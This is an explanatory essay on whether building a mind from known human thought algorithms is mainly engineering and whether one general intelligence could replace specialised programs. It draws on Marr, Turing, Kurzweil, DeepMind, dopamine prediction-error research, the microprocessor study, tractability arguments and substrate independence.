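# Whether building a mind from known human thought algorithms is mainly engineering, and whether one general intelligence could replace specialised programs

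## The two claims and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform or learn a wide range of tasks, including ones its designers did not plan for. One of the oldest proposals for building it is to find out how humans think, write that down as a procedure, and run the procedure on a computer. Two claims often accompany this proposal.

The engineering claim is that discovering the algorithms of human thought is the creative part, and that implementing them on machines afterwards is mainly technical work. The replacement claim is that one general intelligence could take over the work of many specialised programs. These are software or trained models that each serve one task or a narrow family of tasks, such as chess engines and payroll systems.

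If building a mind from known human thought algorithms is mainly engineering, then the science of the mind is the bottleneck, and the work after it depends on budgets and schedules. If one general intelligence could replace specialised programs, a single very expensive project could replace thousands of separate ones.

### Algorithms, implementations and Marr's levels

An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that turns an input into an output. Implementation means making an algorithm run on a particular physical system with acceptable speed, cost and reliability. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished both from the question of what a system computes and why, which gives three levels of description that he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

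Suppose the register has to total $4.75 and $2.80. At the top level, its task is addition. It adds rather than multiplies because addition meets shoppers' expectations. They expect the order of the goods to make no difference, two piles to cost the same whether they pay for them together or separately, an empty basket to cost nothing, and a returned item to cancel its own price.

The middle level is the algorithm, together with a way of writing the numbers. With decimal digits, the register starts on the right. It adds 5 and 0 to get 5, then 7 and 8 to get 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1. Then it adds 4, 2 and the carried 1 to get 7, which makes the total $7.55. A different register could convert both prices to binary, add them and convert the answer back, and the customer would see the same total.

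The bottom level is the physical parts. Gears, transistors, and a child with a pencil can all implement the carrying rule.

The engineering claim gets much of its appeal from this last step. If a child and a circuit can follow the same rule for adding prices, then perhaps a brain and a chip can follow the same rule for planning a journey. But the loose connection between levels also causes a problem, because several algorithms can reach the same goal. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, restates this point of Marr's (*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026)). Nobody can tell from a receipt whether the register worked in decimal or in binary, and a list of everything people can do would likewise not show how they do it.

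The levels are not fully independent either. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while the conventional computers of Marr's day had about as many connections as gates (the elementary switching circuits). A method that needs a huge number of steps to happen at once suits the brain. A programmer can always rewrite it as one step after another, but it may run much more slowly.

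Another question is what belongs at the bottom level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* divides it into the system's internal causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its surroundings. These distinctions aren't needed for a cash register, but someone who believes that thought depends on having a living body will say that moving the algorithm to a chip leaves out part of the mind. The paper draws these distinctions to discuss consciousness, and whether they matter for solving problems is a separate question.

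Much of the recent evidence on both claims comes from large language models. These are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, trained on enormous amounts of text and often on images and code. In the main phase of training, the network predicts the next piece of a text and a procedure adjusts the values to reduce the error. Developers then usually adjust the values further using people's judgements of the model's answers. The finished model takes instructions in ordinary language.

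Nobody wrote down the steps by which a large language model reaches an answer, and its developers can inspect every value in it without knowing what algorithm it follows. This is nearly the reverse of the engineering claim, which assumes that the builders already know the algorithms. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, compare this with the old difficulty of understanding the human mind, and propose studying the models at Marr's three levels with the methods of cognitive science.

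### Six premises

Each claim bundles together several statements that could fail separately. The engineering claim needs these three:

1. Human thinking consists of algorithms that can be stated apart from brain tissue.
2. Those algorithms can run on other hardware at a bearable cost.
3. What then remains calls for technique, not new ideas.

The replacement claim needs another three:

4. The resulting system would be general.
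5. It would take on new tasks without anyone rebuilding it.
6. It would do them well and cheaply enough to displace specialised programs.

This six-step argument is a reconstruction. The people its main ideas come from stated the claims separately, for different purposes, and none of them set out these steps.

Premise 1 is about procedures, but a person also has learned content, such as a vocabulary, a memory for faces and a feel for how a car handles on ice. Researchers might work out exactly how people learn and still have to supply twenty years of experience. In premise 5, "rebuilding" means task-specific redevelopment, the changes people must make to a system before it can do a new task, such as adding a tool, retraining it or redesigning it. Telling the system in plain English what to do doesn't count as rebuilding.

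Premise 6 is the one people most easily take for granted once they have accepted 4 and 5. A chess match shows why they shouldn't. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Demis Hassabis, then a student, later co-founded the AI company DeepMind and led it as chief executive until August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he recalled being more impressed by Kasparov's brain than by the machine. Deep Blue combined hand-written rules of thumb with brute-force search, and it could only play chess. Kasparov could hold his own against it and also speak five languages, take part in politics and drive a car.

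That is a fair description of what Deep Blue lacked, but Deep Blue won the match. Kasparov's mind is a very good example of premises 4 and 5, yet a customer who wanted only strong chess moves would have done better with the specialised machine.

Either claim could also be true without the other. A system might be general without working anything like a human mind, in which case premises 4 to 6 could hold even if the first three were false. Or engineers might succeed in copying human thought but produce a system that needs years of schooling for each profession and a calculator for large numbers.

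### Turing's universal machine

The replacement claim has a precursor in the work of the British mathematician Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one simple action at a time, following a finite table of rules. Each table defines a different machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that the table is, in modern terms, a program. Turing then showed that some of these machines are universal, meaning they can read the table of any other machine and do what that machine would have done. A single universal machine can therefore compute anything that any of these machines can compute.

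For some years the universal machine was only mathematics. The economist David Champernowne, a friend of Turing's, thought that a real one would need a building the size of the Albert Hall, which might have been true with the telephone relays of the time. Electronic components lowered the cost but left the logical design unchanged, so the episode is an early illustration of premise 2: an algorithm may be able to run on a device in principle even if nobody can afford to run it.

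In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing drew the practical conclusion that one machine would be enough for all the different jobs. The "office work" of programming this universal machine would replace the engineering problem of producing a new machine for each job.

Turing was right that one machine could do many jobs, and the computer industry grew up on that idea. A business can do its accounts and forecast its sales on the same computer. The universal machine removed the need to build new hardware for every job, but people still had to write a new program for each one. Turing had warned two years earlier that there would probably be a great deal of this work, because "every known process has got to be translated into instruction table form" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The replacement claim is that one general intelligence would remove the need to write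 a new program for every job too.

Turing's theorem does not show that one general intelligence could replace specialised programs. A laptop with no software is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory, but it can't add up a shopping bill. A universal machine will carry out any table of instructions it receives, whereas a general intelligence would have to work out or learn for itself what to do, and in a reasonable time. Hassabis puts universality and general intelligence close together in McDowell's transcript, where he calls human minds approximate Turing machines and expects AI systems to have the same power. If he is right, that supports premise 1 and part of premise 2, but premise 4 needs a separate argument.

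Turing did see a way to avoid the office work. In 1946 he expected that programmers could hand the purely mechanical parts of their job over to the machine. The 1948 report went further and described networks of simple components that a teacher could train to perform a function. Turing suggested programming the "teaching policies" into a computer as well, letting the system run for a good while, and then checking its progress. So the report that assigned people the office work also sketched a machine that would learn its jobs. Electronic computers barely worked in 1948, and Turing had no way to test the idea at any scale.

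By then Turing also held something close to premise 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was convinced from about 1945 that computable operations were enough to cover all the brain's mental activity. The best-known dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, argues that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of formal rules can prove, and that the brain must therefore do something uncomputable. Turing had responded to this kind of argument decades earlier, saying that mathematicians make mistakes and that a machine also allowed to make mistakes need not do worse.

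On premise 2, he estimated in 1950 that a limited simulation of intelligence would need about a billion bits of storage. That is 125 megabytes, a small fraction of what a phone now holds. Storage on that scale stopped being an obstacle long ago, though the estimate didn't cover what to store.

### Kurzweil's statement and DeepMind's plan

The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil came closest to stating the engineering claim outright. In 2010, during a dispute with the biologist PZ Myers over how complex the brain's design is, he wrote that the goal of reverse-engineering the brain is to understand its principles of operation, and that engineers can then implement those principles in other substrates (physical materials). The statement relies on substrate independence, the thesis that a mental process can run on different materials as long as its organisation is preserved.

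Kurzweil's sentence covers the first two premises fairly directly, but it only implies the third, through the word "implement". How much work implementation takes depends on what researchers know when they begin. An algorithm, strictly speaking, is a list of exact steps, and someone who has the list can start programming. A principle of operation may be much less than that. People who knew why a wing produces lift still had to invent a great many things before they could draw up plans for an airliner. Premise 3 is plausible if "principles" means the full algorithms, but if it means something looser, a good part of the creative work may remain.

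The best-known slogan for the replacement claim dates from the same year, 2010, when Hassabis and his co-founders were seeking money for DeepMind. Their business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that investors were "quite confused". The founders used "solve intelligence" to mean building AGI. They expected that a general enough learning system could be applied to almost anything, and Hassabis had science and medicine particularly in mind.

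DeepMind's plan gives the engineering claim limited support. Hassabis studied neuroscience as "inspiration for algorithmic ideas", and an engineer can take inspiration from the brain without knowing or copying its algorithms. In McDowell's transcript, he also describes building AI as an engineering science that combines creative and scientific work with very demanding engineering, rather than as mere technique. The plan could succeed even if premises 1 and 3 are both false.

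DeepMind also started on step two before finishing step one. Its most celebrated scientific result so far is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis calls AlphaFold a specialised hybrid system, one that borrows many ideas from general-purpose systems but is built to predict protein structure. The company has since broken up the AlphaFold team, though the database and prediction server stay open (Randolph, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*). Hassabis said that, given a free hand, he would have developed AGI more slowly, in a research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and split off specialised systems along the way to cure diseases.

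Google DeepMind still works on both general and specialised systems. On its website, the company says it is committed to "solving intelligence", and it lists "specialized models" for video, music, interactive worlds and robots next to its general Gemini models. This does not refute the replacement claim, which concerns a fully developed general intelligence. At Stanford, Hassabis estimated that AGI would arrive around 2030, give or take a year.

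## What it would take to know the algorithms of human thought

Premise 1 is that human thinking consists of algorithms that someone could describe without referring to brain tissue. How close researchers are to describing them depends on what counts as knowing an algorithm. A person can know what a system computes, the steps it takes, the settings those steps use, or what the system has learned. In a brain, the settings include how strongly nerve cells are connected and the time constants for how quickly they respond.

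Column addition and face recognition are at opposite ends of the range.

| | Adding $4.75 and $2.80 in columns | Recognising a friend's face |
|---|---|---|
| What the system computes | The sum of two numbers | Whose face this is, whatever the light, the angle or the haircut |
| Steps | Start on the right, add each column, carry | Researchers can name some of the brain areas and cells involved, but nobody can write out the procedure |
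| Settings | Base ten, so a column carries at ten | Connection strengths and timings, which nobody has measured across the whole system in a person |
| Learned content | The hundred sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 | Every face the viewer knows, in a form nobody can read out |

A teacher could write everything in the addition column on one sheet of paper, and a programmer could implement it in a few hours. For faces, only the top row is fairly well understood.

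Settings and learned content overlap in a brain, because experience changes connection strengths. They are still worth separating, since measuring every connection in your brain would not by itself show which ones store your grandmother's face.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

Temporal-difference learning, a method for learning to predict rewards, is probably the best example of an algorithm that describes what part of a brain does. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought it into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn. Engineers later used it for their own prediction problems.

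The method deals with rewards that arrive late. A learner could wait until all the rewards are in and then check its predictions, but it would have to remember what it had predicted at every moment along the way. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by comparing each prediction with the next one:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and V(t) is the learner's current prediction of all the reward still to come. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ(t), is the prediction error. After each trial, the learner changes its prediction for each moment by the error at that moment multiplied by a learning rate.

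For example, a light comes on at step 1 and juice worth 1 arrives at step 3. The discount factor γ is 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and every prediction starts at 0. On the first trial, the error at step 3 is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the prediction for step 3 rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at step 3 shrinks to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. There is now also an error at step 2 of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, even though no juice arrives then, so the prediction for step 2 rises to 0.25. On the third trial, the prediction for step 1 starts to rise too, because the prediction for step 2 is now above 0.

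After many trials, all three predictions are close to 1, and the juice produces almost no error. The light still produces an error because nothing signals it in advance, so the prediction jumps from 0 to 1 when the light comes on. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at step 3 is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Certain nerve cells in monkeys behave very much like this. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) reviewed recordings from single neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light appeared, and received a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst after the light instead of after the juice. When the juice did not come, their firing rate dropped well below normal at the moment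 it was due. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed these responses.

The formula also accounts for an odd result in rats. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that researchers later add to the light. The light already predicts the food fully, so there is no prediction error from which the rat could learn about the sound.

The episode supports premise 1, since an algorithm that people had written down and used in machines turned out to match activity in living tissue. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Montague recalled that the first primate study was rejected seven times before it was published in 1996.

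Researchers mainly know what these neurons compute and a plausible set of steps for computing it. The model has to keep track of how long ago the light came on, and Schultz and colleagues gave it a separate signal for every time step. They wrote that virtually nothing was known about how the brain does this. Air puffs to the hand did not produce the bursts, so the signal seemed to cover rewards but not punishments. The signal is also a single number, so it can't distinguish food from water, and an animal that learned from it alone might walk towards food when thirsty.

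Even in this unusually favourable case, researchers still disagree about the steps. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz (2015) also located prediction-error signals in particular neurons of the striatum, amygdala and frontal cortex, which send them to selected groups of cells, whereas the dopamine neurons broadcast a global signal. The 1997 review described dopamine neurons as responding similarly, but in 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard, using an idea from machine learning, reported that the neurons differ in mice. Some behave as if they expect large rewards and others as if they expect small ones, so that together they represent a range of possible outcomes. In 2022 a group led by Vijay Namboodiri argued that dopamine in mice better fits a different rule, one that works backwards from a reward to its likely causes.

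### A chip studied as if it were a brain

The dopamine researchers had a candidate algorithm to compare with their recordings. Most of human thought has no such candidate, but neuroscientists have often hoped that enough data and good enough statistics will reveal the algorithms anyway. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that hope in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying a microprocessor, whose workings engineers already know completely.

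Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A close variant ran the Atari games console. An earlier team had used microscope photographs to reconstruct the chip's 3,510 transistors and all their connections. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated a transistor switching on as if it were a nerve cell firing, then applied standard neuroscience methods.

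One way to study a brain is to damage a part and see what stops working. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested this method on a simulated chip running three video games, disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. The loss of any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and the loss of any one of 186 others stopped exactly one. Those 186 transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors".

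Other methods gave similarly misleading results. A few transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of those examined had any direct connection with it. An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. Average activity in different regions showed rhythms that looked much like brain waves but were by-products of the computation.

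The methods did find some real features of the chip. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity picked out the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Another method tested whether activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers (small stores for numbers in use) influence the accumulator, where results collect, but when the chip ran the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

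An engineering student learns that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result, over and over. The student also learns that a circuit in the arithmetic unit adds binary digits and passes on a carry, which is the cash register's algorithm in another number system. Jonas and Kording had every transistor's state at every moment, but their methods did not reveal this.

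However, the wiring diagram was enough to run the games. Someone can therefore copy a system's behaviour from its connections without knowing its algorithm. Simulations of worm and fly brains raise the same possibility for biology.

Jonas and Kording raised several objections to their own result. Brains are noisier, slower and far more parallel than chips, and they evolved rather than being designed by a small team. Brain areas may also be more modular than the processor, which would make it more reasonable to ask what a single cell responds to. The damage experiments would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation instead of running a whole video game. Jonas and Kording still saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

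"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that better theories would have been the most obvious help. If the researchers had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. Dopamine research went roughly that way, since the formula came first and was later matched to the recordings.

Conscious Entities' *Chomsky on AI* summarises an interview in which the linguist Noam Chomsky argues that statistics on the firing of millions of neurons will not produce understanding. He says researchers must first find the right level of description, identify the computational units and work out the algorithms they run. The blogger agrees about the level but doubts that such units exist, since researchers should have noticed them by now. The chip study weakens that doubt, because the standard methods did not reveal the 6502's many neat computational units.

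### One algorithm or many

How many algorithms the brain uses is a separate dispute. If it relies on one compact algorithm, a single discovery might explain most of human thought. If it relies on hundreds of methods, premise 1 could be true and finding them all could still take several generations of research.

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every patch of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, performs the same basic operation. The tissue looks broadly alike across areas, and on this view an area handles vision rather than hearing because of the input it receives. This has some experimental support. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, cells there came to respond to the orientation of lines. Jeff Hawkins, who worked in handheld computing before turning to neuroscience,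 built on Mountcastle's idea. He argues that each of the cortex's many thousands of columns learns its own models of objects by the same method, and that the columns jointly produce an interpretation.

Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion by estimating how much information the genome holds. The human genome has about three billion letters from a four-letter alphabet, so it takes up about 800 million bytes. Kurzweil estimated that removing the repetition would reduce this to about 50 million bytes, and argued that this limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He also said that the cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

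An adult brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. A list of their strengths, at one byte each, would be two million times longer than Kurzweil's fifty million bytes, so the genome cannot contain it. At best, his figure limits how long the inherited procedure can be, and it does not include the settings and learned content of an adult brain.

Myers, Kurzweil's opponent in the 2010 dispute, objected that a genome does not specify a brain by itself. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* reports that his argument concerned the complicated ways proteins interact as the brain develops. The blog's author adds that development also depends on use. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. On this account, no finished brain exists before the environment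 acts on it, so Kurzweil's figure has nothing to measure. It is also not possible to describe one cortical module and write "repeat a billion times", because each copy has its own connections to other regions.

Skepticblog still agrees with Kurzweil on some points. The author expects computer modelling to reverse-engineer the brain eventually, and notes that neither man thought the brain's design could be worked out from the genome alone.

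Myers's point about proteins best supports the claim that the brain's design is hard to work out from the genome. The laws of chemistry add little to the length of a description, since they are the same for every protein. But it can take an enormous amount of work to determine what a short description produces, and a researcher who has the genome still has nearly all of that work to do. Input from the environment, by contrast, adds information that was never in the genome. So the inherited part of the brain's design may well be compact in Kurzweil's sense without being easy to find.

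Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, did not expect to find a single algorithm for human thought. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he asked what it means to know the number three. A child can count aloud while pointing at things, or match them one by one against a standard set of three. A child can also recognise five as a group of two and a group of three, or as the corners of a pentagon. No single method is very powerful, but a person who gets stuck with one can switch to another. Minsky added that nobody had found, or expected to find, a completely general way to choose the best method for a problem. He held this view despite the General Problem Solver, an early program for choosing methods.

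Minsky took the same view of memory. In remarks published by Edge, he listed database entries, if-then rules, networks of linked ideas, scripts and neural networks as plausible ways to store knowledge, and complained that brain scientists had considered too few hypotheses. He also described a problem that bears on dopamine's role in learning. If you discover a new way to hold a screwdriver so that the screw stays straight, you have to work out which of the ten things you did beforehand mattered. Copying the exact movements won't help, because next time the screw will be somewhere else. Temporal-difference learning can pass credit back from the success to earlier moments, but somebody, or some other part of the brain, still has to supply a useful description of what happened then.

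The two camps may disagree less than they appear to, because one compact learning procedure could acquire Minsky's many tricks. The tricks would then be learned content. Sutton's later argument about learning at scale supports building machines this way. Minsky's position seriously weakens the engineering claim only if many of the methods for learning and for switching between tricks are separate and inborn, since each would then have to be discovered individually. The ferret experiments are some evidence against this for the cortex, but the brain has many other parts.

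### Thinking in a realistic amount of time

A theory of what the brain computes can describe a function that no brain could compute. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij turned this into a test for theories, first in *Tractable Cognition* (2003) and later in a 2008 article. Under her tractable cognition thesis, a function can describe human thought only if a system can compute it with realistic time and memory.

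*Cognition and Intractability*, by van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, gives the example of a hypothetical theory that diners choose the combination of pizza toppings they would enjoy most. With 30 toppings there are more than a billion combinations. A brain that checked a hundred per second would need about four months to check them all, and with 40 toppings it would need three and a half centuries.

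If each topping added a fixed value, the diner could go down the list once and take every topping they like. But a diner who likes olives and pineapple separately but hates them together would get both. If the theory includes how pairs of toppings improve or spoil each other, choosing the best combination becomes NP-hard. If the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP is true, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of toppings.

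A more permissive version of the thesis allows such problems when the difficult part stays small. Suppose only 5 of the 40 toppings affect one another. The diner can try all 32 combinations of those five and judge the other 35 separately, which comes to 67 checks and takes less than a second. Besold and Robere (2013) extended the discussion to AI in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*. *Tractability and the computational mind* covers several cases where the strict version fails but the permissive one holds. It also covers a case in social reasoning where the problems people find hard are not the ones classed as hard in computation theory, so the thesis is an imperfect guide to what people find difficult.

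Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that the original theory can't be saved by saying people use rules of thumb instead of finding the best pizza. A rule of thumb that often gives a different answer computes something else, so the theorist should revise the account of what the brain computes. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) argues that saying evolution gave people a good set of specialised shortcuts moves the problem to explaining how evolution could find them.

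The mathematics behind such arguments changed in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which stated that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of either-or conditions can all hold at once. Some finer results about which problems are intractable assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support. But as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), those results may still be true, and the new algorithm brings no improvement for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman's. P ≠ NP, on which the pizza argument relies, remains open. The new algorithm would not help a brain in any case, because it is still an exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory, as Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation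 of ETH*.

In 2024 van Rooij and other colleagues used a tractability argument against machine learning. Their "Ingenia Theorem" concerns the task of finding, from examples of situations and behaviour, a program that does noticeably better than chance at behaving like a person. They argued that this task is intractable, and that nobody can therefore obtain human-like AI by learning from examples. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) argues that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed. Real learners also have an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make them prefer some generalisations of their data to others. The objection seems right. In the pizza example, choosing is hopeless if tastes can follow any pattern, but much easier if they have some structure that the chooser can exploit.

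### Skill without rules

All of this assumes that there are procedures to find. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, thought the search was a mistake. According to an essay on the iCog blog, he argued that human intelligence consists largely of skills people use without effort in familiar situations, and that common sense is not a body of facts a programmer could enter. A driver who feels the car begin to slide on ice reacts without looking up a rule. Even if someone wrote down everything that people take for granted, the machine would still have to work out which of those facts matter at the moment, since any of them might. Philosophers call this the frame problem.

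Dreyfus's argument is a good one against programs made of explicit facts and rules, but it has less force against learned networks. A trained network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and passes them on, layer after layer. Each step is exact and the list of steps is finite, so the process is an algorithm. But it need not contain a rule like "if the wheels slip, steer into the skid", and people may be unable to work one out from the numbers. The iCog essay mentions software that learned to recognise cats from millions of images without anyone teaching it about cats. Large language models now pick out relevant facts well enough to answer questions on almost any subject, although no programmer has listed which facts are relevant to what.

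The brain might likewise compute without following rules one at a time like a conventional program. Jerry Fodor thought that low-level vision and fine muscle control were computational, but that the way people revise their beliefs was not.

John Searle pointed out in the 1980s that one can map the states of any physical system onto those of a computer, so calling the brain a computer may tell us nothing special about it. Programmers can model a galaxy, for example, but nobody concludes that the galaxy is calculating. Premise 1 therefore has to mean that the brain's own organisation follows the algorithm, not just that a computer could simulate the brain. The dopamine work is evidence for this stronger claim, because the algorithm predicts when particular cells will fire and when they will fall silent.

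If the rest of the brain resembles a learned network, its algorithms may have no description short enough for a textbook. Minsky complained that what neural networks learn is opaque even to the other processes in the same mind. Researchers might one day have the complete procedure by which a person recognises a friend, as billions of numbers, and be able to run it without being able to explain how it works.

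## Whether those algorithms can run on non-biological hardware

Premise 2 is that machines could run the algorithms of human thought at an affordable cost. Like Kurzweil's statement, it relies on substrate independence, the thesis that a mental process can run on different materials.

The idea that thought algorithms can run on non-biological hardware comes from functionalism, a position in philosophy. In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a state counts as pain because of the role it plays. Injury causes it, and the creature pulls away and wants it to stop. An octopus has a very different nervous system from ours, but on this view, if one of its states plays this role, the octopus is in pain. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that different physical systems can have the same kind of mental state. In 1974 Jerry Fodor made a similar point about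 other sciences. People can pay with coins, shells or a signature on a cheque, so economists can have laws about payment even if physicists never find anything that all payments have in common.

The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that nature offers many real examples of multiple realisation, which they say requires two systems to do the same thing in relevantly different ways. They argue that human and octopus vision fail this test. Their argument matters for whether psychology reduces to neuroscience, but an engineer needs only one working machine to show that the algorithms can run on non-biological hardware.

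In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that symbol-manipulating systems, such as digital computers, are both necessary and sufficient for intelligent action. iCog points out that these claims are separate. If a digital computer with the right software is sufficient, it doesn't matter to an engineer that brains are intelligent without being digital computers.

### Running a thought and having a mind

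The question of whether a chip could run human thought can mean three things: whether a computer could carry out the process at all, whether it could do so with a practical amount of computing resources, or whether the result would have a mind. The engineering claim depends only on the first two, because it is about building something that can do what human thinking does.

John Searle's best-known objection, the Chinese room of 1980, is about whether running a program is enough to have a mind. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives questions in Chinese, and uses a rulebook to look up which characters to send back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rulebook and room understands Chinese. Either view is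 compatible with the engineering claim, which requires only good answers, and Searle grants those at the start.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a newer view, biological naturalism, which connects consciousness with being alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth concludes that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on AI's current course, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. His view also leaves open how well an unconscious machine could solve problems. Consciousness would matter to the engineering claim only if it did something in thinking that nothing else could do. An unconscious machine would then make errors that its builders would notice.

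Most scientists accept that a computer could run these algorithms in principle. If human thinking consists of exact procedures, Turing's universal machine can follow them. Brains use continuous quantities such as voltages, which a digital computer has to round off, but nerve cells are too noisy to make use of many decimal places. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an estimate of six or seven bits for the voltage of a neuron, or about a hundred distinguishable levels. This is well within the 32 bits of an ordinary computer number.

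David Chalmers supports substrate independence with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with circuits that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. Since each new part does what the old one did, your behaviour never changes, and at the end you have a silicon brain. Critics answer that chips are too big for the skull, keep time differently and need another power supply. They point to artificial hearts, which surgeons have implanted for decades and still use mainly as a stopgap. These are good reasons not to expect the operation any time soon, but they only slightly weaken premise 2, because a thinking machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull or work alongside living cells.

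### Babbage's engine

Turing's universal machine had to wait for cheaper parts, and the Analytical Engine, which the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing in the 1830s, had to wait far longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, it was to have a memory, a central processor that Babbage called the mill, and a program on punched cards. Its next step could depend on earlier results. Ada Lovelace, who worked closely with Babbage, thought it might even compose music.

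Babbage designed his machine to run on brass wheels. A large model was unfinished when he died in 1871, and nobody ever built the full machine. The first working general-purpose computer that followed a program was Konrad Zuse's, which ran in Berlin in 1941, about a century after Babbage's design. Zuse used relays, small switches with moving parts, which were too slow and unreliable for large calculations. Electronic valves, which have no moving parts, made fast computers possible. Before the war, the engineer Thomas Flowers had installed equipment with more than three thousand valves to control connections between British telephone exchanges. Computing hardware therefore came partly from the telephone industry, much as the chips later used for AI came from video games.

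Calculators could be built from brass, though. In 1990 builders made one of Babbage's simpler ones, Difference Engine No. 2, from the original designs. Babbage's main obstacle was the cost of making so many precise parts, and premise 2 has to rule out obstacles of that kind.

### Objections about energy

Some philosophers think energy use counts against substrate independence itself. They argue that all real information processing needs energy and that the amount depends on the material, so information processing depends on the material too. Turing's imaginary machine avoids this only because it has an endless tape and needs no energy.

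The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses around 20 per cent of its energy, or about 20 watts. In 2020, Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart estimated that an artificial neural network the size of the brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, roughly the output of a nuclear power plant.

The examples show that some materials are much better than others for a given job, not that only one material will do. A lorry burns far more energy than a horse eats, but it still delivers its load. Thinking must also be fast enough, since an animal that recognises a predator too late gets eaten, but that only rules out slow materials. The objection is best treated as a question about how much power the machine would need and whether anyone would pay for it.

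Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, raised a related problem in 2022, which he called "mortal computation". A digital computer keeps its software separate from its hardware, so the same program gives the same result on a million machines. That requires every transistor to act as a clean on-off switch, which takes power. Hinton suggested giving up this separation and letting each device use cheap, imprecise analogue circuits and learn to work with its own quirks. Its connection strengths would be useless in any other device, and everything it had learned would be lost when it broke. Hinton thought this might be the only way to run a network with a trillion connections on a few watts.

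Brains are mortal in this sense. Nobody can copy a violinist's connection strengths into a pupil's head, so the violinist has to give lessons. Hinton's mortal machines would also have to teach one another, by training one network to reproduce another's answers.

*Is the mind a program*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an evolutionary reason to expect that brains don't separate software from hardware the way engineers like to. New mechanisms evolve by using whatever is already there, whether a circuit of neurons or a chemical process inside a cell, and natural selection doesn't favour keeping the two levels apart. The post also says this separation wastes energy in computers, since chips that imitate the brain's layout can be 10,000 times more energy efficient than conventional ones.

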